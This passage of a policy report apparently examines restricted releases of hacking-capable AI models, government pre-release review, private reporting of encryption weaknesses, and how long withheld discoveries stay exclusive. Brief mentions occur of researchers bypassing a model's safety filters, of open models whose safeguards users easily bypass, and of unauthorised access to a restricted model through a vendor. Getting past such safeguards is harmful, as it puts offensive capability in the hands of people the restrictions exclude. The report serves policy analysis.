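Publishing a flaw helps customers protect themselves but also shows attackers where to look. Mosk therefore checked whether attackers used the newly disclosed flaws, comparing the results first with those for the Chinese firms and then with those for 26 large firms from other countries, including Oracle, Intel and several banks. Some of these 26 firms may have joined Glasswing in June, so the second comparison covers only flaws published up to May.

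| Change at the firms with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when disclosed | Down about 70% | Down about 60% |
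| Number exploited | Too few Chinese cases for a reliable estimate | No clear change |

The share of the partner firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. That share can fall even if attackers exploit as many flaws as before. Suppose a firm discloses 100 flaws and attackers exploit 2 of them. If a model then finds 200 more that no attacker knows about, the share drops from 2 percent to 0.7 percent, but attackers still exploit 2. The partner firms' disclosures similarly rose while the number of exploited flaws stayed about the same. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established.

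The extra disclosures did not lead to an obvious wave of attacks. The counts rule out a doubling but are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Most of the zero-days that attackers used between April and September had been developed before the launch, so any preventive benefit would take time to appear. A repair also protects only the customers who install it, and the public list does not show whether they have.

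#### The trouble with comparing Chinese firms

Chinese firms are a useful comparison because they are the only large group that certainly had no access throughout, but they differ a lot from Microsoft or Apple. Before the launch, the 27 best-known firms each disclosed about five flaws a month, compared with 29 per partner. Five companies, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the group's flaws. Limiting the comparison to the 27 best-known firms gives a rise of about 90 percent instead of 120.

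Chinese rules also require vendors to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days and restrict whom researchers may tell abroad. If the authorities had tightened these rules after April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the partners would have looked better by comparison. Mosk found no sign of this, although flaws that officials kept out of every public database would not appear in the data. Chinese vendors published more flaws in their own products after the launch, and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products.

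The attack figures are weaker still. The first evidence that someone has exploited a flaw typically appears 175 days after publication for Chinese products, but usually by the day of publication for the partners' products. Over three months, Mosk had only eight exploited Chinese flaws to compare with 59 at the partner firms.

Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's public models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk allowed for a change at that date, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from about 120 percent to about 63 percent. That correction may go too far, because it attributes to Opus any flaws that partners found with Mythos Preview and disclosed in March. The 40 percent rise relative to other large firms may also be an underestimate, since it covers only the first two months of official access. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the partners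 clearly found and published many more flaws than they would have without the model.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set out a voluntary process that could give the government access to a model before anyone else outside the developer. Security agencies would develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether a model it was building qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to other trusted partners, whom officials would help to choose.

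The 30 days therefore come before a restricted release, which may come well before a public one. The period was up to 90 days in an earlier draft, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The order also directed officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations would have struggled to qualify for the first round of Glasswing.

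The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company that disagrees with a decision can in principle refuse to take part, but the process includes no formal appeal.

#### GPT-5.6 and the question of consent

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned open access. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

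The Center, a left-leaning advocacy group, argues that the programme is voluntary in name only, because developers have seen what can happen to companies that don't cooperate. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day GPT-5.6 launched. This is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's position. The company might have agreed anyway, but after the action against Anthropic it could not assume that refusing was safe.

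The restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks, which is a minor problem if defenders used the time. The lack of published rules is a bigger problem, because a longer or less justified delay could be imposed in the same way. The Center gives a hypothetical example in which the government treats the Republican Party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election but excludes its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out if it did.

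#### An unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. The tests and the threshold for covered models are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but a White House official said this did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Reports conflict on who had seen it before officials presented it to companies on 4 August. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies had yet to see the details.

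Public information about the framework comes mostly from people who described it to Axios. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, which would involve several agencies, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. If these limits apply to the developer's own staff, they would restrict internal deployment, which most release rules do not restrict.

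The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, much as export rules exempt published information. The strictest process therefore applies to developers who have kept the most control over their models.

Companies that attended the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Companies that were not invited did not know the terms, so they would struggle to decide whether to take part. The public also did not know which trusted partners would get early access, or whether they could include foreign governments. Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

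The tests should stay secret because publishing the exact questions could let developers train a model to score just below the threshold and show attackers which skills officials feared most. These risks do not justify hiding how the government chooses partners or how long a review may last. In the 1980s the NSA reviewed cryptography papers under published rules, which included a committee for disputes, while keeping its own knowledge classified.

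### Restricting some uses of a model

Withholding a whole model also keeps people from using it for ordinary work. By June, Anthropic was trying to restrict help with hacking without restricting ordinary work. Anyone could use Fable 5 to write software or summarise documents, but only vetted users of Mythos 5 could get full help with cyberattacks and defences.

Filters also block legitimate security work, because a request to write an attack looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or someone testing a repair. Anthropic responded with its Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded in October to three levels of access for security professionals who qualify. All three levels include Mythos 5.1 and relax some of the filters, and the Glasswing members moved to one of them. Access had begun with a list of invited organisations, but people could now apply for it, and Anthropic decided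 which applications to accept.

By November the division covered biology as well. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 describes one model with two sets of safeguards. The public can use Fable, which has strong protections in both hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A company is therefore making some of the judgements about legitimate need that the American biosecurity board was unable to make in 2012. The company's task is easier in one respect, because it can withdraw access from a user who misbehaves, whereas the board could not have taken back the details of a mutation once a virologist had read them.

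OpenAI took the same approach in its September plan for Astra, which reserved the strongest hacking features for trusted testers. Both companies now withhold less from most customers, but the public versions are safe only as long as their filters work. That concern was behind the June dispute over the Amazon researchers' bypass.

### Whether a head start for some is worth the inequality

Anthropic argued that giving the model first to companies that maintain widely used software would let them fix flaws before attackers had equally good tools. In June 2026, it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and feared that some would release them without safeguards. It also said that the United States and its allies should keep a decisive lead in AI, so it did not intend the benefits to be equal across countries.

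Mosk's results support the first half of this argument. The partners found serious flaws and repaired many of them, and nothing suggests that publishing those flaws caused a surge of attacks. Many people outside the programme also benefited. For example, a hospital in Kenya that runs Windows gets the repairs made by Microsoft, which is a partner.

Organisations that depend on other software get less of this protection. A repair to Windows does not fix flaws in a bank's own payment system or in the software a small company sells to clinics. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. About 200 had Mythos Preview in June, at most roughly one in a thousand. Companies without access also had to compete for customers with large vendors that could find their own flaws faster. Anthropic offered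 everyone else a weaker scanning product, based on its public models, that was available immediately.

The shortage of people to repair flaws partly justifies widening access slowly. If a company already knows of more flaws than it can fix, better tools will mostly add to its list of unfixed flaws, which would be valuable to a thief. But each vendor has its own engineers, so a backlog at Google is no reason to exclude a software company in Brazil whose engineers could be fixing its own products.

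Excluding Chinese companies is the hardest case to judge on security grounds. Tenda, TOTOLINK and TP-Link sell routers around the world, and attackers use flaws in such devices to build large networks of infected machines, so foreign households would be safer if these companies fixed the flaws. However, a company with Mythos Preview could also search other people's software for flaws, and Anthropic could not easily have prevented this while letting the company check its own products. Chinese rules would also require the company to report flaws in its own products promptly to the government. It would be safer for a partner outside China to scan the routers and send the results to their makers, but the makers would still have to report the flaws to Beijing, perhaps before customers had installed a fix.

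Friendly countries also have reason to worry. Reddy, writing from outside the United States in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, discusses what the order means for other countries' access to frontier models and their independence in AI. Mosk points out that Anthropic's private restrictions work much like an export control, because they divide a strategic technology along geopolitical lines. If developers keep releasing their strongest models this way, a country's software security will depend partly on whether an American company, and increasingly the American government, gives that country's firms access. The members added in June came from more than 15 countries, which leaves well over 150 countries with no known member.

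## The 2026 encryption weaknesses reported to government and not published

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding flaws in software. The model also found flaws in the mathematics of encryption, which are harder to fix because everyone who relies on a weak algorithm has to switch to another. Anthropic published its first results of this kind in July 2026, and they affected no encryption in use at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses in encryption that is in use, which they reported to the US government instead of publishing.

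### What Anthropic published

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) described two attacks. The first was on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures that resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a competition that NIST opened in 2022, and it had survived two years of expert review.

HAWK depends on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In effect, the public key shows the grid after a secret rotation, and anyone who works out the rotation can forge signatures. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make this easier, but not whether an attacker could find one in HAWK. Mythos Preview found one, which reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical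 to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which removes much of the reason for choosing it.

The second attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles data in 10 rounds, and cryptographers measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer. The best earlier attacks on seven rounds relied on a huge table of stored results, and at one stage the attacker had to try 256 values to find the right entry. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try them. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but together with some other speedups it made the attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical because the target would have to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a trillion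 years at a trillion messages a second.

Each attack cost about $100,000 in computing, and the staff who supervised the model were not specialists in the field. They could check the HAWK attack by running it. The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct, because nobody can run it.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the government and industry partners, and then published both papers in full. The decision was easy because no deployed system used HAWK or seven-round AES. Anthropic added that researchers should consider what to do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected real systems.

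On 30 November the company published four more papers, this time on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards that organisations are now adopting. The papers concern a quantum algorithm for attacking the mathematics behind both standards, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern keeps keys small but which attackers may be able to exploit. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for current systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

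Anthropic had shown these papers in advance to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of independent cryptographers. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that the group found the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, reached a similar view in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She added that the papers neither improved any attack that runs on an ordinary computer nor weakened systems built on unstructured lattices. Outsiders could reach these judgements within days because they had the papers.

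### The private reports and the request to pause

Anthropic and OpenAI independently found the unpublished weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and they have deliberately withheld the exact dates. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private conversations with the government began in the summer, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

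Journalists agree that the government then asked for a pause, but they differ on who stopped work and when. They all rely on unnamed sources and may share some of them.

- The Information reported that in mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to keep its AI systems away from any mathematics that might help break encryption. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".
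- *The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, some weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal relays both this report and The Information's.
- VandeHei wrote on 6 December that the administration had asked the companies to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them had.
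- Reuters reported the same day that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Its story, which appears in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November.

The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, reported that the agency described its work with the companies as a joint defence against foreign spies. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, presented the reply as pushback against reports of the request. But the NSA did not deny the request in the quoted statement, since it could ask for a pause in code-breaking research and still maintain that it was not slowing technology in general.

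The companies have not confirmed a pause either. Their joint statement of 5 December said, in the present tense, that they test their models' cryptographic abilities. This is hard to reconcile with a complete stop, though they may have meant their usual practice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming the government's role when he said on a podcast that it had correctly claimed the right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. The request was therefore probably real, but how far each company complied is uncertain.

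The NSA may want a more lasting arrangement. Reuters' sources said the agency had sent the companies proposed rules that would require US security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work, give the agency a "first look" at significant findings, and make the companies limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because the government had classified it. The proposals go well beyond the voluntary review of papers that the NSA ran in the 1980s.

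VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the government handled the encryption findings.

### The warnings of December

The public learned of the private reports on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three offices said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" and named no company or algorithm. The NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, sooner than the companies had expected. Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft,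 endorsed its advice.

The warning came two days after Anthropic's lattice papers, so many readers could not tell whether the agencies meant those papers or something else. The difference mattered because, if ML-KEM had been in danger, the government would have been telling everyone to move to a weakened standard.

NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It advised organisations to prioritise their most critical systems. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the statement did not clearly address the private findings and that NIST did not link to it from its home page or news pages.

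On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI cleared up some of the confusion by saying that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, did not affect the post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They still did not name the affected algorithms or explain how badly the findings weakened them. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes the resulting "information vacuum", in which people online predicted that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

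### Who knows what

Some people outside the two companies and the NSA also have real information about the weaknesses. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had also received a briefing. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

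| Group | What it knows | What outsiders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own findings, methods and discovery dates | Whether each has seen the other's methods |
| NSA | The companies' reports, and the results of its own AI tests of encryption standards | Whether it had already found the weaknesses |
| NIST | Anthropic's published research | Whether it has the private findings |
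| Other large technology companies | At least Cloudflare received a briefing | How much detail they received |
| Outside cryptographers | A few know the details, and the rest work from clues | How many know |
| Other governments | Britain received a briefing | Whether any others did |
| The public | Some current encryption is weaker than experts believed | Which algorithms, and by how much |

Whether the NSA already knew matters because it has a history of keeping code-breaking discoveries to itself. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which is some evidence that GCHQ, at least, did not know of it, though an agency that had known would have a reason to keep quiet.

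### What users could not judge

For example, managers of a hospital that sends patient records over the internet could learn from the December statements that they should adopt post-quantum encryption quickly, but not which systems to replace first.

If the weak algorithm protects the keys that encrypt traffic, a spy who recorded a hospital's messages this year could read them later, even if the hospital upgrades in the meantime. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If the algorithm only produces signatures, old messages stay private, and the danger begins when someone can forge a signature.

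The managers also need to know whether an attack requires a quantum computer, since nobody has built one large enough. In June, President Trump ordered federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods by 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures, and to finish the move by 2035. On 27 October, NIST published a timetable with the same three dates, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*. Five weeks later, NIST promised a faster timetable. A schedule based on the arrival of quantum computers may be too slow if ordinary computers can exploit the new weaknesses, but the hospital has no way to tell whether they can.

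People therefore looked for clues in what the NSA had told operators of classified networks. It had told them to find and remove several methods, including some that websites, software publishers and cryptocurrencies use widely. It did not say that anyone had broken these methods, and none of them is currently approved for those networks. For systems that could not yet upgrade, it suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic library, inferred from the list that someone might have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but added that cryptographers use this word differently from most people. They can call a curve broken if an attack on it takes less computation than its intended security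 level, even if the attack is impractical.

Other clues conflicted. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The *Financial Times* cited two people familiar with the findings who said the findings did not compromise 2,048-bit RSA, which protects many websites. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice. Elliptic curves were the best guess, but a hospital could not safely base its plans on that guess.

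Bitcoin's price fell below $52,000 that week, before anyone could settle the matter. Bitcoin's owners prove ownership with signatures based on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so a practical attack on such curves might let thieves spend other people's coins. Reuters attributed a dramatic fall to the announcement of 2 December, although rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher were already circulating. Traders could not tell a theoretical weakness from a practical attack, so holders who sold could lose money even if the alarm was false.

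The warning had some of its intended effect. Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to post-quantum encryption, and Cloudflare set a deadline of 2027. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that security experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption still advised businesses to move quickly. Organisations that do not know which algorithm is weak have to hurry to replace all of them. But Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000 computer changes, and that the work could take important systems offline.

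### Reasons for silence and objections to it

The main argument for withholding the details is that defenders need time. No update can make a weak algorithm strong, and some equipment has built-in encryption that can't be changed during its working life. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know as much as anyone about the danger and have good engineers, had expected their own migration to take several years, and their accelerated plan still runs into 2027. If they published a working method now, attackers could use it against everyone who had not yet migrated.

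Officials also feared theft, especially by China. The NSA said foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" the companies' models, research and people. VandeHei points out that the companies are responsible for their own security. The risk of theft is an argument for pausing the research as well as keeping it secret, because a pause would leave spies no new results to steal.

Goldwasser supports careful disclosure when defenders need time, but not slowing down discovery. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and a pause leaves other weaknesses in place for an adversary to find. She also doubts that a few American companies can keep a mathematical discovery to themselves. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument does not depend on it.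 The two companies cited her article in their joint statement and added that "American labs are not the only research labs".

Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would simply do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up most of the lead it was meant to protect. However, the 90-day figure is for the models' general ability. Nobody has published evidence of how close Chinese laboratories are to these findings, and one that had them would probably not announce it.

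The objections therefore apply much more strongly to the pause than to withholding the method. In March, Google similarly announced how few qubits an attack on cryptocurrencies would need but kept the circuits secret. The hardest choice is whether to name the affected algorithms. Naming them would let hospitals and banks decide what to replace first. It would also tell attackers where to search, and the researcher in Rennes needed only two months to match Google's circuits. But attackers can already read the NSA's list and Schneier's post. If the guesses about elliptic curves are right, official silence now hides little from capable attackers and still leaves ordinary users unsure what to fix.

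## How long withheld knowledge stays exclusive

Even if nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics, as Soghoian argues, a lead might last for weeks or for decades. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the weaknesses in current encryption within months of each other, so neither can have had exclusive knowledge of them for long.

Withheld knowledge can stop being exclusive in several ways. A rival may make the same discovery independently, an outsider may steal it, or an employee may leak it. If outsiders can query a withheld AI model, a rival can copy it through distillation, training its own model on the answers. If prices fall, many more laboratories may be able to afford a search that only a few could before. A holder can also give away part of the secret by suddenly going quiet, because other experts can infer from the silence where to look.

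### A simple model

Suppose that *n* rivals are searching, and that each makes the discovery at a rate of *r* a year. For small values, *r* is close to the chance that a given rival succeeds in a given year. Let *l* be the yearly rate of leaks of every kind, including theft and copying, and *t* the number of years since the discovery. If the rates stay constant and all these events are independent, the chance that the holder is still alone is

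exp(−(*nr* + *l*)*t*)

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. With invented numbers, five rivals at 2 percent each and a leak rate of 3 percent add up to 13 percent a year. The holder then has a 52 percent chance of still being alone after five years. With ten rivals, the chance is 32 percent.

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions, because people who look for the same thing often use the same tools and follow each other's work. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) cites this case and adds that two well-known researchers had recently published so many flaws in one Microsoft program that others could guess it was a good place to look.

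The assumption that rivals succeed independently fails most badly when they use similar AI models. If ten independent rivals each had a 3 percent chance of making the discovery within a year, the holder would have a 74 percent chance of still being alone at the end of it. If all ten ran the same model in the same way, they would succeed or fail together and count as roughly one rival, raising the holder's chance to 97 percent. But the holder probably made the discovery with a similar model, which could probably make it again for a rival. Each rival's yearly chance, *r*, could then be far above 3 percent, and the exclusive period would depend mostly on when a rival gets a comparable model and uses it on the same problem.

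### Evidence from software flaws

Zero-days provide the best data on rediscovery, because vendors record who reported each flaw and when. Two studies from 2017 reached apparently different answers.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, studied 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. A private group had developed them between 2002 and 2016 and kept most of them secret. Ablon and Bogart calculated how many of the flaws outsiders would discover and publish each year if the holder checked its stockpile annually and threw out any exploit whose flaw had become public. The median was 5.76 percent a year. At that rate, about 74 percent would still be secret after five years.

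In the same report, Ablon and Bogart also followed 127 of the exploits individually, using a method that accounted for flaws still secret when the study ended. Half became public within about five years, and the average life expectancy was 6.9 years. At a constant rate, that average means 13.5 percent of the remaining secret exploits become public each year, leaving 48 percent secret after five years. The stockpile figure is lower than 13.5 percent partly because it is a median of yearly percentages that varied widely. The stockpile also included flaws that programmers had accidentally removed while rewriting code, and others whose status was uncertain. The estimate from individual exploits is the better guide to how long a secret lasts.

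Herr and his co-authors, at Harvard, examined 2,679 reports of mostly serious flaws in Chrome, Android, Firefox and OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second party found it independently, which happened in 340 cases, or 12.7 percent. In their first version, from July 2017, they gave a higher rate, which they said had reached 19.6 percent in 2016. They lowered the estimates that October, after learning that Google's automated testing system had generated some of Chrome's duplicate reports.

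| Source of the estimate | Rate per year | Still exclusive after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, stockpile in the median year | 5.8% | 74% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 56% |
| Herr and colleagues, all four programs | 12.7% | 51% |
| Ablon and Bogart, individual exploits | 13.5% | 48% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 29% |

Each rate in the table covers all outsiders combined, so it represents the full sum *nr* + *l* and does not need to be multiplied by the number of rivals.

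The five-year figures for the Harvard study are rough extrapolations. Its method can detect a second discovery only between the first report and the repair, since few people report a flaw that the vendor has already fixed. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month. For Android, the share of flaws rediscovered rose to 13.9 percent after one month and 21.6 percent after six, then hardly changed. It may have leveled off because repairs ended the count, or because the easiest flaws were rediscovered first and the rest would stay exclusive much longer. The RAND data also suggest that some flaws are easier to find than others. A quarter became public within a year and a half, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

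The remaining differences come largely from who was searching for flaws and what kind they were looking for. The private group wanted flaws suitable for government operations, and about 60 percent of its exploits attacked software whose code is not public. The Harvard data cover open-source software and include flaws reported by anyone, regardless of skill. The Harvard team also objected that the RAND sample was small and that other researchers could not check it because it was secret.

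Both studies probably underestimate rediscovery. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws become public. A spy agency or criminal gang that finds the same flaw has good reason to keep it secret, and its discovery would not appear in either dataset. The Shadow Brokers' leak of hacking tools stolen from the NSA provides one small check. Somebody else had already discovered one of five serious flaws in the leak. Herr and his colleagues advise scepticism about the resulting 20 percent rate, since nobody knows how typical those five were.

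A holder also cannot easily tell which secrets will last. Ablon and Bogart compared flaws by type, by operating system and by whether the code was public, and found that none of these reliably predicted how long a flaw would stay secret. An attacker who rediscovers a flaw has little work left before they can use it, since the group Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into an exploit.

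These rates describe people working without modern AI. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the AI security start-up AISLE found all twelve of the flaws that OpenSSL's maintainers fixed in a single release in January 2026. Some had been in the code since 1998. A good model may find in one search a flaw that people would probably have missed for another five years. This also shortens the time that attackers are the only ones who know about a flaw. Mosk found that attackers were already exploiting a smaller share of the Glasswing partners' flaws by the time of disclosure, which is consistent with defenders finding flaws before attackers did.

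### How soon other AI models catch up

A rival can gain the abilities of a withheld model without rediscovering any particular fact, because any model that is about as good will do. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models at hacking. The strongest open model in their tests was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks, and Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier, in longer simulated attacks. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

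In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a separate index from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that a later model, GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months.

These estimates compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The leading open models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap, but a Chinese company could keep a stronger model to itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has compared the two countries' models directly. It found that both had improved at hacking since early 2025 but that the Chinese models had stayed behind throughout, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

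CAISI and the UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test in which a model is given a known flaw and has to build a complete working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

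A large gap in scores can still close quickly. Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to a few partners in June. About five months later, anyone with enough hardware could run a model that matched it on these tests. Anthropic had expected other developers to need 6 to 12 months.

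All of these lags start on the day a developer releases a model, even if only to partners. The developer's own staff have the model earlier, so their lead over outsiders is longer than the published figures. Nobody outside the companies can measure the lag behind the unreleased models that found the encryption weaknesses.

The exponential formula also describes this kind of catching up poorly. It assumes that the risk of losing exclusivity is the same every month, but a restricted model may have no open equal for several months, until a rival publishes the weights of one and everyone gets the capability at once.

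### Falling costs

As the cost of a search falls, more rivals can afford it. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Each attack that Anthropic published in July took about $100,000 of computing. If that kind of work became cheaper at the same rate, the same search would cost about $7,700 after one year and less than $600 after two.

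That is an illustration rather than a forecast. Epoch's figure describes how cheaply people can repeat what released models already do, and it doesn't measure the cost of a new discovery. The price of using a withheld model also can't start falling for outsiders until somebody releases an equally good one. Once that happens, the change can be rapid. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that the open models in AISI's July study were also much cheaper to run and that users could easily bypass their safeguards.

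Lower costs raise *n* in the formula because more rivals can afford to search. Suppose five rivals can afford it, each has a 2 percent chance of succeeding per year, and nothing leaks. The holder then has a 61 percent chance of still being alone after five years. If the number of such rivals doubles every year, that chance falls to about 1 percent. The students who copied GPT-2 for $50,000 were an early example of this effect. A holder who plans around only today's competitors will overestimate how long a secret can last.

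### Theft, leaks and copying

By 22 April 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, news organisations were reporting that unauthorised users had used the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, CAL-CSIC, says that three people got in through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic revoked their access and reported no other problems of this kind.

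The damage was limited because the three people could use the model but had no copy of its weights. A stolen copy can be much worse. The Shadow Brokers published stolen NSA tools, one of which made the WannaCry worm possible.

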